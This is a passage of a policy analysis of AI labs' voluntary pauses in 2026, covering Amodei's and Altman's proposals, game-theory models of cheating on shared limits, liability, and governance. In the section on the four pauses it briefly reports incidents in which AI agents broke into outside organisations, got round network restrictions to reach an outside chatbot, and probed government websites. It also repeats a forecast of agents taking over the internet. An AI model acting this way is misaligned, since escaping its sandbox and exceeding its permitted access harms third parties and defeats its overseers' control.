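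No leading developer announced a pause. That spring, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. In May, Google announced it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA held partly because the people who proposed it were doing the experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no say over a frontier training run. Blue and Hogan also point out that the biologists stopped first and used the pause to write their rules, whereas the AI principles came years before anyone asked for a pause. They thought the industry's pursuit of profit made a real moratorium very unlikely.

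Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers objected to the letter's case for a pause, arguing that it exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for existing harms.

Amodei objects that a pause would have achieved little in 2023. He compares studying the risks of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. But the letter proposed using the pause to write shared safety rules. Developers could have started on those rules without a more capable model to study, and the rules would have been useful in 2026.

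### Four pauses in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the option to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules. In July Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, Axios reported.

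Both companies then paused some of their own work.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned frontier run | Existing products | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders, and the riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Less risky training | Several weeks |
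| OpenAI, September | An agent in a training run got round network restrictions | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next generation of models, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks for pretraining; until misuse detection improves for releases |

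OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. News agencies gave different reasons why OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent contacted an outside chatbot it should not have been able to reach. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

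In all four cases, the company decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart. OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but did not say when it ended.

### Amodei's plan in September

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

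That forecast is his own, and he offered it as a worry and not as a calculation. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, who would examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
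2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, while taking seriously the risk of secret cheating.

The steps could overlap. The first makes the others more credible, because a company is more likely to keep to a limit if it can check whether its rivals do. ABC News reported that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

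Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. According to NDTV Profit, he wanted developers to use the time to run their systems more carefully, make models behave as intended, understand what happens inside them, and test them better. Observers could use this list to judge whether a delay has worked, though it is less clear how much progress on each item would be enough to speed up again.

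Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the first step drew a matching promise from a rival within days. But the two governments that the third step most needed were both hostile. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

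### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had since moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. The company first wanted better protection against theft of the models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and more progress on alignment, meaning getting a model to act as its developers intend. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He also set out what he wanted from Congress.

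Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were following them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers.

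Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies if they did not slow down. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, six weeks might equal about three months of progress at the old rate. The real loss is probably smaller, since Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

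Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

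Anthropic could answer much of this criticism with little effort. METR employees already work inside the company, and they could confirm the original date, the new date and what the company did in between.

### The waiting periods

Anthropic also began an experiment aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research ways to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait across the industry, lasting 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the legal wait would apply before a developer used a much more capable model to develop its successor.

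Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next one.

A fixed wait becomes more important as development speeds up. If AI models eventually help build their successors in almost no time, a 14-day wait would still limit a developer to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. At present, new generations take months to build and researchers can use the previous model while they wait, so a 14-day wait slows Anthropic only slightly. A fixed wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be than the last.

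The rule depends on two definitions that Anthropic currently controls. One is what counts as advancing the frontier. A law would have to define this carefully, or a developer could train a series of slightly better models and claim that none of them advanced it. The other is what counts as safety research. A model that finds errors in training code, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

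The legal wait is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for a federal law:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block unacceptably dangerous ones.
- Developers would have to host embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to observe the waiting period.
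- Regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match.

Such a law could stop a run before it produced a dangerous model, which SAFA's planned rules would not do. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that risk assessments and tests would restrain a company determined to evade them. He also notes that developers have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their trade secrets.

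### Altman and Brockman's statement

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Its first principle is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Its second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

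They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI system could be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. Amodei worries mainly about AI advancing faster than safety work. Altman and Brockman would also limit how far AI advances, at least until people are ready.

They suggested testing capability with perplexity and other measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI promised to publish its figures over time, although doing so could help competitors.

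Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to use tools or carry out long tasks. But it is a much weaker guide to what the model learns later. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss much of the progress that developers now make through reinforcement learning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

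For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want developers to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it without permission. Altman acknowledged in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that the proposal was "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot".

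Amodei welcomed the publication of perplexity figures. Both companies want developers to prove that they have improved safety before they make models much more capable, but they differ mainly on who would enforce this. Amodei wants a law because he does not think voluntary measures will reach every company. Altman and Brockman call for shared standards and say that society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but they give governments no specific job. OpenAI's emphasis has changed noticeably since June, when it stressed the role of democratic governments.

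### Did anyone pause together?

As far as the public record shows, none of the four pauses was coordinated. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made a pause conditional on a rival's, and no other developer is known to have paused in response. Both companies may have been holding back some reinforcement learning in August, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own models. Altman and Brockman wrote that they make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

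Competitors kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India says led to OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, whose article is hostile to Anthropic. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by 1 December, when HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* linked to a report on them. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding to delay pretraining.

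These releases show that customers could keep buying better models from one developer while another held back. They don't prove that rivals took advantage of a pause, because the companies may have trained the models months earlier. The effect of a pause on pretraining would also show up long after its announcement.

Google also seems to view self-improvement differently from Anthropic. The day before Amodei asked for a legal speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's rapid progress, according to Constantin. Google may have safeguards it considers adequate, but it has not announced a waiting period like Anthropic's.

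OpenAI and Anthropic lost more ground than necessary by pausing at different times. OpenAI stopped its most capable models in September, and Anthropic put off pretraining in November. If they had stopped comparable work for the same six weeks, neither would have lost ground to the other, though both might have lost some to Google, Meta and Chinese developers.

Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian countries would build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply to a pause that included China and that each side could verify. In his critique of the second essay, thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support one. Amodei might not, because his other reasons for opposing a pause are that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely.

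<!-- Note for the editor: the brief asked for Alaga and Schuett's "Coordinated Pausing", but the research tool marked that paper "not to be used". This section therefore does not cite it or set out its four versions; the account of how a pause would work draws on the other sources and on general reasoning. -->

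## How commercial incentives weaken voluntary limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to pause in 2026 and for how long. A shared limit would be harder to keep, because a developer would have to comply even when it was losing customers and thought nobody would notice a breach. Whether it complied would depend on how much it could gain by cheating, how soon its rivals would find out, and how much it cared about what happened afterwards.

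### When keeping to a limit pays

Developers choose between slowing down and racing with every training run, not just once as in the prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, the others can punish it later by going back to racing. Economists call this a repeated game.

Suppose a developer earns R in each period while everyone complies, T (for temptation) while it secretly cheats, and P (for punishment) after its rivals find out and the agreement collapses. T is bigger than R, which is bigger than P. The developer weights next period's earnings by d, between 0 and 1, relative to this period's.

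If it always complies, its earnings are worth R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If it cheats and its rivals take L periods to notice, it earns T for L periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − dᴸ) + dᴸP]/(1 − d). Complying is therefore at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − dᴸ) + dᴸP. Rearranging gives:

dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. If rivals notice after one period, the developer complies as long as d is at least 0.5. If they take three periods to notice, d must be at least the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79. A bigger temptation raises both thresholds.

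| Smallest d at which complying pays | Rivals notice after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| T = 20 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

An ordinary company could meet these thresholds easily. If a period is three months and the company discounts future profits at 10% a year, d is about 0.976, so the company would comply in every case in the table. A company is therefore unlikely to break an agreement out of impatience alone.

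Doubt about whether the agreement will last is more dangerous, because d also has to include the chance that the agreement survives to the next period. With T = 20 and three periods to detection, the same company would cheat if it saw a 6% chance each quarter that something else, such as a new government or a breakthrough by an outsider, would end the agreement. If embedded evaluators cut the detection delay from three periods to one, the company would comply unless it put that chance above about 20%.

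The formula also assumes that rivals can always punish a cheat, which may be false for AI. If d = 0.9, T = 10 and detection takes three periods, complying is worth 60 and cheating about 42. But cheating might produce a lead so large that the developer keeps earning 10 every period whatever its rivals do. If the chance of that is above about 31%, cheating is worth more than complying. If such a lead were worth 50 a period, a chance of a little over 5% would be enough. A developer that expects AI to start building its own successors soon might think its chance of such a lead is at least that high.

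The formula also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a developer could easily mistake a rival's good luck for cheating. It counts only the developer's own earnings, so it leaves out fear of a disaster as well. Executives who have that fear have an extra reason to comply, but they also have a reason not to punish a cheat, because punishment means rejoining a dangerous race.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that repeated interaction cannot sustain cooperation on AI. Dasdan points out that the classic result about repeated games needs patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. Economists have since extended the result to cases where players observe one another imperfectly, so the condition on observability is less strict than he suggests. The need for endless repetition is a bigger obstacle to cooperation. If everyone knew which training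 run would be the last that mattered, each developer would cheat on that run and, expecting the others to do the same, would have little reason to comply on the one before it. Dasdan also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas a developer can slow down a little and see whether others follow.

### A race that happens only once

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a single race with no later rounds. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI and avoids a disaster with probability s. Every team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

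Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win. If it chooses safety level s, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just under s − 0.2. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be about s − 0.2, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It lets the leader win only if e × s is no more than 0.2, so the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is 0.2/e.

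If the teams think losing is as bad as a disaster (an enmity, e, of 1), the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a disaster is 80% likely. If e is 0.25, the leading team can choose 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. Enmity is probably greater between American and Chinese developers than between two companies in San Francisco.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With e = 1, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners.

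The paper finds, surprisingly, that the race is least dangerous when teams don't know their own capabilities, and that the risk tends to rise as they learn more about themselves and one another. A leading team has more reason to give up some safety if it knows a rival is close behind than if it doesn't know where it stands.

This is compatible with the repeated game, in which developers comply because they can watch one another. Developers need to know whether their rivals are respecting the limit, but they are better off not knowing how good their rivals' models are. An embedded evaluator could report that a developer had stayed below a compute cap without publishing the model's scores. OpenAI's promise to publish perplexity figures may therefore have a drawback, since rivals could use the figures to judge how close the race is.

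The race model is very simple, with one winner and safety work that always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work also makes an AI system more reliable, which customers will pay for.

### Do fewer companies make an agreement easier?

A handful of companies can meet, agree on who is bound by a limit, and quickly notice if one of them starts an unusually large run. Dasdan cites Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources such as fisheries, which found that small groups with clear boundaries, monitoring and gradually increasing penalties often managed them without a central authority. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, but they largely lack such boundaries, monitoring and penalties.

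Concentration can also make cheating more rewarding. If twenty companies were near the frontier, one that cheated and got three months ahead would still face close competitors, which would keep its prices down. If there were only three, it might be the only seller of the best model to the world's largest customers. If concentration reduces the time to detection from three periods to one but doubles T from 10 to 20, the threshold for complying falls only from 0.79 to 0.78.

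Those numbers are invented, and under the usual theory of cartels, small groups are easier to hold together because each member has less to gain by cheating. If two companies share a market equally, each could gain the other half by cheating, while each of twenty companies could gain the other 95%. Frontier AI will follow this pattern unless being the sole leader is worth far more than being one of several, and nobody has reliable figures on that.

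Developers who don't join also limit what a small group can achieve. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the leaders paused for six months and open-model developers didn't, the leaders might no longer be ahead when they restarted.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with what its models could do. It removed that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

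That argument may well be right, but it is also good evidence that competition weakens voluntary limits. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, and it gave up its most demanding promise because of what its rivals might do. In June it made a new pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse.

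OpenAI left itself a similar way out when it revised its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind had done so two months earlier, writing in its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

A conditional promise can still be useful. In the repeated game, cooperation survives because each developer complies as long as the others do. This works if they agree on what counts as a breach and can tell when one has happened. Under the current clauses, each company decides for itself whether a rival's behavior is bad enough to release it from its promise, while knowing little about its rivals' training. One reckless developer could give all the others an excuse to lower their standards.

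Anthropic has sometimes delayed models without waiting for others to do the same. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. That delay began the month Anthropic removed its pledge, and in November the company delayed pretraining another model. Anthropic still showed restraint after removing the pledge, but rivals and the public can no longer count on it.

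### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October gave the most detailed public account so far of how a frontier developer makes its money. Its revenue figures are more useful than its risk section, which takes up more than 90 of the 335 pages. Companies selling shares routinely list every danger they can think of, as a finance professor pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so a warning in that section does not mean the company expects the problem.

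Anthropic told investors that it must keep releasing increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue, and that Anthropic warned its precautions might leave its models improving more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

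The 80% figure exaggerates what a delay would cost, since many customers would have stayed with the older model. But they could leave quickly. In the first half of 2026, 83% of revenue came from customers who paid for what they used, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The newspaper also cited the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that monthly revenue growth had fallen from 88% in February to 4% in September.

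Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, while the company was still holding Mythos back, and by 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weaker third quarter partly on disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI, but also mentions claims that demand is lower in the summer. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from Anthropic's models falling behind. A developer can apparently withhold its best model for months and keep growing, as long as the models it does sell are better than its rivals'.

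Enforcing safety rules can cost an AI company revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of roughly $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company expects that share to fall as enforcement improves, and it will lose some of this revenue as a result.

Anthropic has also promised to buy computing power, with estimates of the total ranging from at least $417 billion, in Yeni Şafak, to nearly $1 trillion, in The Irish Times. The estimates differ partly because of whether they include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or that may never take full effect. Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone come to about $269 billion, and Anthropic owes most of this whether or not it uses the chips. It can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at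 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Yeni Şafak calculated that $417 billion in commitments equaled nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. At the third-quarter pace, they equaled just over six years. Growth therefore makes these commitments much easier to afford, and a developer that stopped growing would struggle to meet them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

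Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that this money will keep the companies from slowing down. That is probably true of a long pause but too strong for a short one. Anthropic owes the payments whether or not it trains anything, so a pause doesn't add to them. It could also use its training chips to serve customers. Demand would probably be high enough to keep them busy, since the company listed a shortage of computing power among its main risks, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. And it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough for more than three years of computing at its current spending, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $10 billion a quarter. The pressure would increase after many months without a new model, as customers began to leave while the payments continued.

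In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to slow this process, known as recursive self-improvement, across the industry. The two positions are compatible if he thinks Anthropic can go slowly without falling behind only when its competitors have to as well.

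### The day the shares rose

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to WPXI. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value. If investors believed that any safety delay would ruin a developer, the shares should have fallen.

But there were several other reasons to buy that day:

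- MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to a major index at the close of trading, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. Funds that follow the index had to buy the shares.
- Several banks had begun to recommend the shares, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026). The price had also recently fallen below $83, which attracted bargain hunters.
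- The shares were already recovering. They had risen about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).
- Over the weekend there had been rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown.

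Nolan also reported that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the day's rise came later. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier. The newer part of Amodei's essay was a proposed law that would also slow Anthropic's competitors, which investors might have liked for reasons unrelated to safety.

It was only the company's seventh day on the stock market, so there was hardly any record of how much the shares normally moved. The rise shows only that a six-week delay did not cause a panic. It is very weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay.

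A fall in Anthropic's valuation in October is just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. This suggests they cared a great deal about growth, but AI shares were falling worldwide at the time.

### Liability and insurance

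If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, cheating on a safety limit would be less profitable. In the repeated game, a 25% chance each period of paying damages of 40 would reduce T, the payoff from cheating, from 20 to 10. With three periods to detection, the threshold for complying would then fall from 0.92 to 0.79. Liability would also apply to developers that never joined an agreement.

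Legal liability works less well for the largest risks. Amodei worries about an incident that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic raised about $107 billion from its share sale and a private placement in November, which would not cover that damage. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once the damage exceeds its assets, a bigger disaster costs it nothing more. After a catastrophe that killed most people, no courts would be left to hear lawsuits.

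Competition can also push companies to take risks that they know could be expensive. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, even though aircraft makers have always known that crashes lead to lawsuits. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the aircraft's grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages when a small accident could easily have become an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay something for the risk of that disaster while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case he means, although a court would have to estimate how much worse it might have been.

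Insurers could assess developers' safety before an accident, as the nuclear utilities' insurer does using INPO's reports. Lower premiums for safer training would give developers a reason to comply every year. But insurers base prices on past losses, and frontier AI has had few. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Developers also don't need insurance to start a training run, so a careless developer could go without it.

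A government could require developers to insure one another, much as the Price-Anderson Act in effect does for nuclear utilities. Each developer would pay part of the cost of a rival's accident, so it would want to know how the rival trained its models. This is the most promising use of insurance for AI developers because it would give them some of the shared interest that made INPO work. It would require a new law, and developers would have to let someone see enough of their training to price the insurance.

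### Customers and investors

A few large customers could put real pressure on every developer by refusing to buy from any that kept evaluators out. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some large customers are free to reduce their spending.

Business customers have little reason to demand limits on risky training runs. A bank that buys access to Claude will ask for protection against leaked data and faulty code. It suffers no more than anyone else if a training run goes badly wrong, but it alone would be at a disadvantage if it used a weaker model while its competitors used the best one. Customers might instead settle for a safety label, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed that companies can earn one without doing much.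 Governments are better placed to set conditions, because they buy a lot of AI and are supposed to consider the public's safety.

Investors have the same problem, and their contracts can make it worse. A developer that has promised minimum payments and could default if its growth slows has a financial reason to keep releasing models. Lenders and cloud companies could instead write contracts that make it easier to pause. For example, a supplier could agree to postpone minimum payments while an independent evaluator has a training run on hold. The supplier would charge for this, but the price would probably be small if halts were short and rare.

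Google and Amazon could offer Anthropic such terms now, since they are both its suppliers and its shareholders. However, they also sell competing AI models. Other developers would reasonably worry if a competitor helped decide when they could afford to stop.

### Corporate structure

Anthropic's structure is meant to protect it from investors who want it to go faster. Its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

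So outside shareholders could not have voted down the November delay. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for the company and reduce the value of employees' pay. But a developer with more than $100 billion in the bank could put up with that for some time.

This arrangement is weak because it lets the founders put safety first without requiring them to. They were in charge both when Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February and when it delayed pretraining in November. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A charter could go further by naming a condition under which training must stop and letting only the trust lift the halt. No leading developer has such a rule.

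OpenAI's history suggests that even a board with formal control may not be able to use it. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute was about his candour, not about pausing a training run, but it showed that directors can't easily overrule a chief executive backed by the staff and a major investor.

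### Employees

The same episode shows how much power employees have when they act together. They are hard to replace and very productive. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. If a hundred pretraining specialists refused to work on a training run that broke a shared limit, the company would struggle seriously to carry it out.

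American labour law also gives employees more freedom to act together than competition law gives their employers, although labour law mainly protects complaints about employees' own working conditions. Employees see things that rivals and regulators don't, so they could help detect cheating sooner.

Employees often have a financial interest in opposing voluntary limits. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis over Sam Altman's firing put that sale at risk. Since Anthropic's public listing, its employees have been reminded daily of how much they could gain from faster growth. Anthropic gives some employees special votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This may favour people who care less about getting rich, but their charities still receive more if the share price rises.

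Some researchers have resigned, which attracts attention but also removes people who might have objected to the next training run. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that Jacob Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day of the share sale. Others have stayed and criticised the company from inside. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests whether models behave as intended, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

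Employee pressure has worked best against specific projects that earned little money. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons. Google removed that promise in February 2025, when military AI had become a much bigger business.
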